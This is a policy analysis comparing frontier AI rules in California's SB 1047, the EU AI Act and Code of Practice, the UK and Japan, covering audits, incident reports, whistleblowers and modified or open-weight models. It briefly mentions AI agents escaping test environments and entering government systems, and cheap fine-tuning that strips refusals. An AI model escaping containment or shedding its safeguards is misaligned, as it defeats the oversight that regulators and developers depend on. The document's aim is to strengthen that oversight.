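| 4. Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Security, shutdown capability and protocol before training; assessment before most internal use |
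| 5. No proof of safety before release | Assessment and test records before release |
| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | Reports to the Attorney General |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | Attorney General could ask a court for an order |
| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | No special rule for open weights; the general ban on unreasonably risky releases applied |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Lawsuits by the Attorney General |
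| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report risks |

The hardest gap to close is between test results and a decision about release. A tester can establish that a model broke into a simulated network in three of ten attempts. That result doesn't determine whether the company should release the model, because somebody must first decide how much risk is acceptable. SB 1047 would have left the initial decision about acceptable risk to developers, as the EU's Code does. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide.

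That principle is sound but would be difficult to carry out, because ministers would have to quantify, or at least clearly describe, a danger such as help with a biological weapon. No government in this comparison has done so.

Several of the other gaps are worth closing only together. Officials with a right of access but no power to halt deployment would learn more about a dangerous model but could not stop its release. If they had only the power to halt deployment, they would have to rely on the developer's own tests to decide when to use it. Incident reporting is useful by itself because each report can warn other companies about a failure they might repeat.

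The gap in coverage of training and internal use has become more pressing since California debated its bill. The committee cites AI agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. A test just before release cannot prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. SB 1047 handled this better than a release-based rule because its duties began before training.

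Irreversible release mainly means publishing a model's weights. The committee observes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models, which could become part of the British economy before anyone knows what they can do. A British law couldn't stop a company in China from publishing weights online, but it could restrict the use of those weights by companies in Britain.

The committee does not expect one law to close every gap. It proposes five approaches together: targeted regulation of known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the closest to SB 1047.

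It also calls for a regulator separate from UK AISI. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had made a similar demand in September, calling for a new oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

Keeping testing separate from regulation makes sense because developers are more likely to give an unprotected model to scientists who can't fine them, and to tell those scientists about problems that are only partly understood. But if the regulator could demand the institute's results, companies would soon treat talking to the institute as talking to the regulator. Without that power, the regulator would have to repeat much of the institute's work with staff it would struggle to hire.

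### What the government plans instead

Ministers have so far preferred smaller steps. On 12 October 2026, the day after news of the American reversal, the government promised to extend two pilots in which frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The Cabinet Office also announced work on responding to incidents involving AI agents, identifying and reporting near misses, and supporting AI verification, the field of checking companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

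On legislation, the government said only that it would "explore" strengthening parts of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services such as hospitals from AI risks, including loss of control. The same day, the institute published technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*), but developers do not have to follow it.

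In his speech that day, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he argued, but they had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. The comparison supports his point that expertise matters as much as legislation. But it is awkward for the government's policy, because the 1833 law gave the inspectors the right to enter the mills, while UK AISI has no right of entry, despite having many more people.

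The clause that the government proposed later in October would change this by letting officials inspect AI companies and test their products. It is unclear whether the clause will become law. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would extend to data centers, require reports of serious cyberattacks within 24 hours and toughen fines. Its description of the bill's main contents did not include an inspection power.

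Burnham's main proposal that day was a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wants members of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on. The UK will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Under the compact, people would stay in control of AI, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage those risks. Countries would also commit to keeping AI from bad actors. Burnham also offered the institute's testing to companies that want it.

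Metreweli went further in a speech on 5 December, calling for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release. She compared this with safety assessments for aircraft and medicines. The next day, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring such tests. His answer makes a general testing law unlikely in the near future, but it does not rule out the October clause, because a government can reject compulsory tests for every frontier model and still want the power to inspect a particular company.

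As of early December 2026, the UK government had not introduced a frontier AI bill. It had also declined to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that more than 70 MPs and peers backed the ban and that the government considered it the wrong approach.

### Is voluntary access good enough?

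Reynolds argues that Britain has little bargaining power because American and Chinese companies develop nearly all frontier models, and British organizations mostly rent them through subscriptions and cloud services. If Britain alone required a test before release, a developer could launch elsewhere and leave British hospitals and banks without the newest tools, including those that find security flaws. The rule could therefore make the country less safe.

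This is a risk, but Reynolds probably overstates it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's Code, which requires far more paperwork than a British test would, and the AI Office can legally demand access to their models. This shows that companies will accept a good deal of regulation to keep a large number of paying customers, though it doesn't prove that they would accept the same from Britain, which is a much smaller market.

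A better argument for the voluntary system is that companies allow deeper tests when they cooperate willingly. A statute can force a developer to provide a model, but it is harder to write one that makes the developer switch off safeguards, explain odd results and send a newer checkpoint. UK AISI has had at least some of this help from the companies whose models it tests most. The voluntary system also let the institute begin work in 2023, whereas a law would have taken years and would probably have required tests that are now useless.

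The system's weakness is that it works best with companies that already take safety seriously. A developer with something to hide can decline testing without penalty. A legal right of access would clearly help with such developers, even if they cooperated poorly.

It is less clear that such a right would have prevented the September interruption. The White House had only made a request, and the right would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a legal reason to refuse. But if the administration had insisted, each company would have had to choose between the two governments, and American developers depend far more on their own government than on Britain's. Britain could then have kept the new models off its market, which is the outcome Reynolds wants to avoid.

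The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. Companies could keep cooperating with the institute's scientists voluntarily, while a reserve power applied to those that refuse. The government's October clause could become something like this if it is still under consideration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead suggest preparing for the institute to lose early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private evaluators and to lead research on verification. Both jobs are useful, but ministers would not learn from either what an unreleased model can do.

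### Japan's smaller institute

Japan AISI is more like its British counterpart in name and legal position than in what it does. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity, and several ministries help run the institute.

The main output of Japan's AI Safety Institute so far is guidance that companies can use to test their own systems. In September 2024, it published a guide to what an AI safety evaluation should cover, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. A companion guide explains how to plan and carry out red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The guides are useful to companies that build products on other firms' models, such as a bank adding a chatbot, and Japan has many more of these than companies that train frontier models.

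They help much less with the grave harms on the government's new short list. To find out whether a new American model can break into a power company's network, Japan would need access to the model and staff who can build a test like Zero Energy. Japan AISI had only about 30 people in late 2025. That December, the government planned to double the institute's staff soon and eventually expand it to about 200, using the British institute as a model.

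Japan's institute will probably find it harder to hire technical experts than to fund them. UK AISI attracts experts despite paying less than the private sector, partly because they can work on unreleased models. Japan will have more difficulty recruiting until developers give its institute similar access. The planned penalties could help indirectly, since a company that may have to answer officials' questions under threat of a fine has more reason to cooperate with their testers beforehand.

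### ENISA and the institute SB 1047 relied on

The EU combines legal power with separate technical agencies. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, had access to frontier models in September 2026, the same month the White House interrupted Britain's access. ENISA advises governments and helps them prepare for cyberattacks but doesn't enforce the AI Act, so its position is closer to UK AISI's than to a regulator's. It covers only one of the four risks named in the Code. If a company refuses to cooperate, the EU's AI Office can make a legal demand, which no British body can do.

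SB 1047 would have imposed legal duties on developers but left California with almost no staff to test their models. Legislators had removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, and the Attorney General's office has lawyers but not the technical staff to build cyber ranges. If a developer's records indicated that its model could not help with a biological weapon, the state would have had to rely on private auditors, or hire experts for a court case, to check the claim. The bill was worse than the British system at finding dangers, though it gave officials more power to act on those they knew about.

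SB 1047 would have required developers to consider applicable guidance from sources including the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024, the month California's legislature passed the bill, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. Like UK AISI, it could test models only with the companies' consent.

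In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the federal institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title. The center still evaluates models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its job now includes guarding against what the administration called burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It has since published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's.

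The change would have made SB 1047's standard of care depend partly on a federal agency whose priorities a new president could change within months. Developers also had to consider guidance from other bodies, so the change would not have left a gap in the bill, but it would have made California's own guidance more important. The Government Operations Agency would have had to write that guidance without its own laboratory.

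## Audits, disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers

Under SB 1047, California would have had no testers of its own, so it would have relied on private auditors, company documents, incident reports and whistleblowers to learn what developers were doing. The EU's AI Office has similar sources, while British and Japanese officials still depend mostly on what companies choose to tell them.

### SB 1047's yearly audit

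From 1 January 2026, the developer of a covered model would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, the auditor would check the company's compliance with Section 22603, which contained nearly all of the developer's safety duties, and could see unredacted material. The auditor's report had to include:

- a detailed assessment of what the company had done to comply
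- any violations the auditor found, with any recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had the power to do their job
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The company had to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full version.

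Much of this is ordinary audit work, since an auditor can establish from files and interviews whether a company has a protocol, ran the tests it promised and can shut its model down. But Section 22603 also contained the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. To assess compliance with those, the auditor would have had to judge whether, for example, the company's safeguards against biological misuse were good enough. The bill didn't require the auditor to test the model, so that judgment would probably have relied on the company's own test records.

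The first auditors would also have had little official guidance. The Government Operations Agency's binding audit rules were not due until 1 January 2027, a year after audits were to begin. Until then, the bill referred only to "best practices for auditors", few of which existed for frontier AI.

The bill banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The Attorney General could sue an auditor who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly, for up to $100,000 per repeat violation and $10 million in total for related violations. These penalties were carelessly drafted. One clause made auditors liable, even without intent or recklessness, for violating paragraph (6), but that paragraph contained the developer's duty to publish the report. The drafters probably meant paragraph (7), which contained the ban on misrepresentation. The $50,000 limit for a first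 violation mentioned only the section on computing clusters, so a court would have had to decide whether it also applied to auditors.

### Outside evaluators in the EU

The AI Act allows a provider to evaluate its own model. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must have the model tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, according to the chapter's text on the Future of Life Institute's site.

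These evaluators examine the model itself, which SB 1047's auditors didn't have to do. The company must give them enough computing power, time and access, which can include access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The company may not store or analyze the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission, because it could otherwise learn the questions and train its next model to pass.

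Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk, and the company must know of no other difference that would make the new model more dangerous. This exception is useful for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but a new flagship will rarely qualify.

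The other exception applies when a company can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. It can then go ahead without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A company could abuse this exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. However, its model report has to justify the lack of an evaluator, so the AI Office can challenge weak reasons.

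The European think tank interface, which supports outside assessment before release, called this requirement arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting process. Industry objected that it went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who led part of the drafting, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", as CSIS reports. American legislators have also been divided. California's legislators added outside evaluation to SB 53 and then removed it, and New York's dropped a similar duty, but Illinois enacted one.

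The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also bars signatories from retaliating against independent evaluators who publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not endangering public safety or misusing confidential user data. A signatory normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. SB 1047 had no such protection for outside researchers.

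Neither the UK nor Japan requires an audit or an outside evaluation of a frontier model. UK AISI's voluntary tests come closest.

### What companies disclose and who can read it

SB 1047 let a company redact the public copy of its protocol only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The company had 30 days after any material change to publish the new version.

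The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the yearly statement of compliance, which went to the Attorney General. It had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause and how serious they could be. The officer also had to explain how they had verified compliance, including which documents they read and which outside experts they relied on.

The most useful part of the statement was an assessment of the risk that the protocol would not be enough even if staff followed it. Executives would rather not put such doubts in writing. If a chief technology officer had written that the protocol was sufficient and someone then used the model in an attack, investigators would have known whom to ask about that judgment.

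The bill exempted the protocol and the audit report from California's Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. It did not exempt the statement of compliance or incident reports, so journalists could have requested them, although the records act's general exemptions, such as the one for investigation files, might have blocked some requests.

The EU regulator receives much more information than the state would have under SB 1047, although less is made public. A signatory must give the AI Office its model report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Besides the risk assessment, the report includes the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) and a list of topics on which the model should refuse instructions. It also outlines the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months, whereas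 SB 1047 did not require developers to tell the state about their future plans.

The public gets only summaries of the framework and the model report, and only when publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Officials must keep the rest confidential because Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires them to protect trade secrets and source code.

Publishing a protocol lets university researchers, competitors and journalists look for weaknesses in it at no cost to the state. When only officials can read the full documents, the number and skill of those officials matter more. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36 just before enforcement began, far fewer than the 100 safety staff the Code's drafters had wanted.

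On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has also opened a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. These companies may notice missing documentation before officials do.

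Britain has no comparable disclosure duty for frontier developers. In Japan, Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act lets the government gather information, but companies face no penalty for withholding it. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports that members of the working group reviewing the Act think this voluntary system works in some respects but not others. The minutes include one opinion that certain disclosures may now need binding law.

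### Trade secrets and the shortage of auditors

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. An auditor who works for two competitors learns how both operate, and a detailed record of biological tests could help the people the tests are meant to stop. SB 1047's findings acknowledged that publishing full protocols and audit reports might reveal proprietary information or threaten public safety.

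But these are mainly reasons to control access. A company can have auditors sign confidentiality agreements, read sensitive files on its premises and leave without copies. Evaluators who need a version of the model without safeguards pose a greater security risk, because someone could steal that version from them or through their accounts. Under the Code, companies are to consider this risk and add suitable protections.

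The shortage of qualified people is a more serious problem. Few people have the necessary combination of skills. A good evaluator of biological risk, for example, has to understand both laboratory work and language models, and the developers are trying to hire the same people. The number of audits would be manageable, since SB 1047 and the Code's safety chapter were both written for a small number of developers, and a few capable firms could check them all.

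With so few customers, evaluators also find it hard to stay independent. If a firm has four clients that pay equally, losing one costs it a quarter of its revenue, and each client knows this when it reads a draft report. Financial auditors have had the same problem even with far more customers. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen approved its accounts and earned about $52 million from it, more than half of that for work other than auditing.

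The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but doesn't specify how much income from one client counts as dependence. SB 1047 left the detailed independence requirements to regulations from the Government Operations Agency. Under both, the company could choose its own evaluator or auditor, which is the weakest part of each design. A regulator could instead assign evaluators from an approved list and charge the companies for them.

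Even an imperfect outside check would be useful, because companies' own testing has been uneven. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Some of the others may have run tests without reporting them. An auditor with access to their files could have found out which ones had, even without expertise in biology.

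This is a good argument for SB 1047's modest kind of audit. Checking that a company did what it promised takes fewer rare skills than testing a model, so a shortage of evaluators is not a reason to skip the audit. The few people who can test for the worst dangers should spend their time on models more capable than any before them, and the Code's exception for similarly safe models helps them do that.

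### Incident reports

SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". The increase had to come about in one of these ways:

- the model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
- theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorized access to or escape of the model's weights
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
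- unauthorized use of the model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

SB 1047 required a developer to report an incident to the Attorney General even if nobody was hurt. The developer had 72 hours from learning of the incident, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened, so it couldn't delay the deadline by waiting for its investigation to finish.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) summarizes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. All of these are harms that have already occurred.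 The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list and sets reporting deadlines.

The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on that duty, but the guidance does not apply to reports about general-purpose models.

| Regime | What has to be reported | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
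| SB 1047 | Incident that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | None specified |
| AI Act alone | Serious incident | Without undue delay | No timetable |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | At least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days after that |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same |
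| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Same |
| UK | No duty specific to frontier AI | None | None |
| Japan | No duty at present; reports to the government proposed in November 2026 | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

The two definitions lead to different results in ordinary cases. If a user died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, a signatory of the Code would have ten days to report the death. SB 1047 would probably not have required a report, because the death wouldn't show that a mass-casualty event had become more likely. If an AI agent escaped a test environment but staff stopped it before it did any damage, SB 1047 could have required a report within 72 hours. Under the Code, the escape might count only as a "near miss", which a company has to consider in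 its risk assessment but doesn't have to report separately.

### A theft of model weights

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 4 October 2027, a developer's security staff notice a huge transfer of data from a server that holds a frontier model's weights. By 3 p.m. on Wednesday, they have confirmed from the logs that an intruder copied all of the weights.

Under SB 1047, the deadline depends on how much the staff knew on Monday. If the transfer was the size of the model and went to an unknown address, they probably knew enough to reasonably believe that a safety incident had occurred, and the report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday. If Monday's alert looked like a routine backup, the company has until 3 p.m. on Saturday. Either way, the theft must be reported only if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm. If the model can help with cyberattacks, the company would have trouble arguing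 that the theft doesn't increase that risk.

A signatory of the Code has five days to file its first report after it becomes aware, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. The deadline is Saturday, 9 October, if the count starts on Monday, or Monday, 11 October, if it starts on Wednesday. The report must give, as far as the company knows, the dates, the harm and any victims, the chain of events, the model involved and what the company is doing about the theft. It must also include any action the company recommends to officials. The analysis of root causes can come later.

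The company then has to update the AI Office at least every four weeks. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the company has repaired the harm where possible and assessed and reduced the related risks, even if it never recovers the stolen copy. If the incident is resolved by 1 December, the final report is due by 30 January 2028.

A provider that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it doesn't have to report stolen weights yet, because theft of weights isn't on the Act's list of serious incidents and the intruder may not have harmed anyone. The AI Office could answer that the theft seriously harmed the company's property, though that part of the definition seems meant to cover other people's losses. Reporting such thefts is one of the few duties that signing the Code clearly adds.

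In the UK, the developer would not have to report the loss of the weights as such to UK AISI or anyone else. If the intruder also took customers' personal data, the developer would normally have 72 hours to inform the data protection authority, but that report would be about the customers, not the model's capabilities.

Japanese law has a similar gap. Article 16 lets officials analyze cases in which someone has already violated people's rights, and members of the working group have asked whether the government should be able to demand reports when there is only a risk of a violation. The draft that officials presented on 11 November 2026 would require companies to report to the state so that it can collect information about risks. 日本時事新聞's account of the draft gives no deadline and doesn't specify whether companies would report each incident or file regular updates.

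SB 1047's 72-hour deadline was the better one for this theft. A stolen model can be running on someone else's computers within hours, and hospitals and power companies can prepare only if somebody warns them. The bill didn't specify what a report had to contain, so a company could meet the deadline with a few lines. But it required no follow-up, so the Attorney General would have had to ask for more. The Code handles the weeks after the theft much better, and its deadline is shorter than SB 1047's when critical infrastructure has already failed. A regulator could combine the two by asking for a short alert within 72 hours and the Code's fuller reports afterwards. California's later law instead set a longer deadline of 15 days for most incidents.

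### Whistleblowers

All of these channels except outside evaluation depend heavily on records the company controls. An employee may know that a team skipped a test or that a manager rewrote a test's conclusion.

Under SB 1047, developers and their contractors could not have stopped an employee from going to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner, or retaliated against one who did. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the company was violating Section 22603 or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground would have applied even if the model was not a covered model and the company was breaking no law, which is important in a new field because a danger may appear before there is a rule against it.

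The bill's definition of "employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who helped to assess or manage the risk of critical harm. A freelance biologist who tested a model for two weeks would have had the same protection as a permanent employee. But the definition didn't mention former employees, and the new protection didn't cover people who went to the press.

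Developers also had to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports, open to contractors' employees as well. They had to update the person who made a report at least once a month and keep the records for seven years. Every quarter, they had to share the reports with officers and directors not implicated in them, so a manager could not withhold a complaint from the board.

Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblowing Directive to reports of violations of the Act. This explicit protection began on 2 August 2026. The directive covers more people than SB 1047, including former staff, job applicants, suppliers, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation, as Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for potential whistleblowers. A company that dismisses someone who has made a report must prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with it. Whistleblowers may reveal trade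 secrets where this is necessary to expose a violation and in the public interest. They may also go public in some circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to respond or the danger is imminent.

The directive protects reports about suspected violations of EU law, so an employee who thinks a model is dangerous but legal has weaker protection than SB 1047 would have given. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks from models that a company uses only internally.

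The AI Office has had its own reporting tool since November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language from people with a professional connection to a provider, and officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors and shareholders among those who can use it.

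The biggest limit on the EU's whistleblower protection is that it requires a working relationship governed by EU law, and most employees of the leading American developers have American contracts. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the AI Office about a model sold in Europe, but the directive won't protect her if her employer fires her for it. SB 1047 would have protected people where most of these companies are based, though only if they reported to California's own officials.

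British law is broader than the EU's in that the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law. The Act also overrides confidentiality agreements that would stop them from making a protected report. A researcher worried that a model could help someone make biological weapons could probably rely on it. But the UK has no frontier AI regulator to report to, and the Act generally excludes people who are genuinely self-employed.

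Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act covers only violations that can lead to criminal penalties or administrative fines under several hundred listed laws. The AI Promotion Act has neither, so an employee who reports that a company ignored the government's advice under that act gets no protection from the whistleblower law. Amendments that take effect in December 2026 introduce criminal penalties for employers who dismiss or discipline people for making a report, and extend protection to freelancers, but they don't cover dangers that break no listed law. If Japan adds penalties to the AI Promotion Act, legislators could also extend the whistleblower law to violations of the new safety duties.

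## Modified models, open weights and computing providers

Audits and incident reports work best while one company controls the model, but many models soon leave that company's control. Customers fine-tune them, software firms build them into products, and anyone can download and change an open-weight model. Lawmakers then have to decide whether to hold the company that trained the original, whoever modified it, or the company that rents out the computers responsible for the changed version.

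### Derivatives of a covered model

SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for most copies and modified versions, which it called "covered model derivatives". The text that the California Legislature passed lists four kinds:

- an unmodified copy
- a copy that someone changed by means other than fine-tuning, for example by giving it access to tools
- a copy that someone fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
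- a copy combined with other software.

The developer's duties on cybersecurity, incident reporting and shutdown capability covered only the derivatives it controlled, so a company that published its weights didn't have to be able to shut down copies that others controlled.

The duties that applied at release had no such limit. The duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases covered derivatives too, no matter who made or ran them.

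This would have affected open-weight models most. Users can run them without filters and fine-tune their refusals away, so a court would have had to look mainly at the model's underlying abilities. The bill did not ban open weights, but a company would have struggled to publish a model lawfully if only its trained refusals stopped it from helping with a biological weapon.

SB 1047 voided any contract term, including one in a license, that made people take on a developer's liability under the bill in exchange for using its products. Courts could also disregard a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid liability, such as an empty subsidiary that published the weights.

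### When the modifier became the developer

Under SB 1047, a firm that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. It would have had the same duties as a company that trained a model from scratch, starting with a safety and security protocol before fine-tuning began. From 2027, the state could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar threshold, as with initial training.

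In the version of the bill that the California Legislature's privacy committee analyzed in June 2024, any copy fine-tuned below the compute threshold was a derivative. Legislators later added the $10 million figure, and the final text counts such a copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than that. As an odd side effect, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $3,000 to remove its refusals was, on a literal reading, neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one.

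The drafters probably didn't intend this, since almost anybody can make cheap modifications. A court could have closed the gap by treating the altered copy as the original covered model, because its weights still came from a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The developer's protocol also had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning, whatever it cost.

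### The EU's one-third rule

Under the AI Act's preamble, companies can turn an existing model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

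The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's compute because processing the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would cover minor changes to large models and miss substantial changes to small ones. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, a fixed number applies. For a model with systemic risk, that number is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

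A modifier that passes the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the new version is just as capable. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the full safety duties of Article 55. According to the Commission, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. By the same logic, the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including those that remove safeguards.

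The one-third rule applies only to parties other than the model's original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, explains that a provider's changes to its own model never create a new model. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API, who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights, which is normally the provider.

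The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that they should not have to take on every duty because of a small change. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold.

### A $12 million modification

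Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for more than $100 million. The firm fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 operations for $12 million.

Under SB 1047, the firm is above both thresholds. It becomes the developer of a new covered model and needs its own protocol, tests and yearly audits. In the EU, the calculation is:

(4 × 10^25) ÷ (2 × 10^26) = 0.2

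One fifth is less than one third, so the firm is not a provider, and the original provider remains the only company with duties for the model. This result is hard to defend because a company that trains a new model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations has the full safety duties, while this firm uses more than three times as much compute and has none.

The EU result could still change. The firm can count the parameters in the downloaded weights, but to estimate the original compute it also needs to know how much data the developer used or how long the training took. If it can't find out, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^24, which the firm exceeds twelvefold. The one-third mark is also only an indicator, so the Commission could find that the firm had significantly changed the risk if it used the whole run to teach the model virology.

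The example assumes that computing became cheaper between the two runs. The firm pays 30 cents per 10^18 operations, and at that price the original training would have cost only $60 million. The original model stays covered even though prices fell. The table shows other fine-tuning runs on the same model at the firm's price, assuming that the firm knows the original compute.

| Fine-tuning run | Share of original compute | Responsible under SB 1047 | Responsible under the AI Act |
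|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations, $3,000 | 0.005% | Original developer, if a court closed the gap in the text | Original provider |
| 3.2 × 10^25 operations, $9.6 million | 16% | Original developer, if a court closed the gap in the text | Original provider |
| 4 × 10^25 operations, $12 million | 20% | The firm | Original provider |
| 7 × 10^25 operations, $21 million | 35% | The firm | The firm |

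SB 1047 handles the $12 million run better. A firm that can spend that much can afford to test the result, whereas the original developer can't test a version it has never seen. The difference between the two laws also grows with the size of the original model. If a developer trained a model with 10^27 operations, a European firm could add 3.3 × 10^26 without becoming a provider, which is over three times the compute threshold SB 1047 set for an entirely new model.

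Neither threshold measures danger well. Removing a model's refusals takes very little compute, while teaching it to write better legal briefs in twenty languages could take a great deal. Both laws rely on the original developer to foresee the modifications that are most worrying and need the least compute.

### Why the EU's open-source exemption stops at systemic risk

The AI Act exempts the providers of some open models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, because published weights reveal little about the data used to train the model.

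To qualify for the exemption, a model must have a license that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and can't charge for any of this. A license for research use only doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users, as Meta's licenses for its Llama models have done. The license may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

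The European Commission explains that the exemption exists because open models support research and are already transparent. Those are sensible reasons to excuse a small developer from paperwork, but they don't apply to the safety duties, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reduce its ability to help with a cyberattack. Providers of models with systemic risk therefore have all the duties, including the three above, whether or not their models are open.

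The guidelines also settle who counts as the provider of an open-weight model. If a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, the developer, not the repository, is the provider. But if a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market from its license, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway becomes the model's provider. That could leave a small software firm with duties for a frontier model whose training it knows almost nothing about.

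### Developers, providers and users in Japan

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business divide companies into developers, providers and business users, with separate recommendations for each. A company that trains a model is a developer, one that offers a chatbot built on it is a provider, and a bank whose staff use the chatbot is a business user.

The November 2026 outline for binding rules would place most of the duties on firms that supply AI to others. 日本時事新聞 reports that the rules would apply to "AI service providers", meaning those who offer information-processing services that use AI. The outline suggests lighter treatment for companies that embed another firm's AI, but this is meant for AI whose safety the law already ensures.

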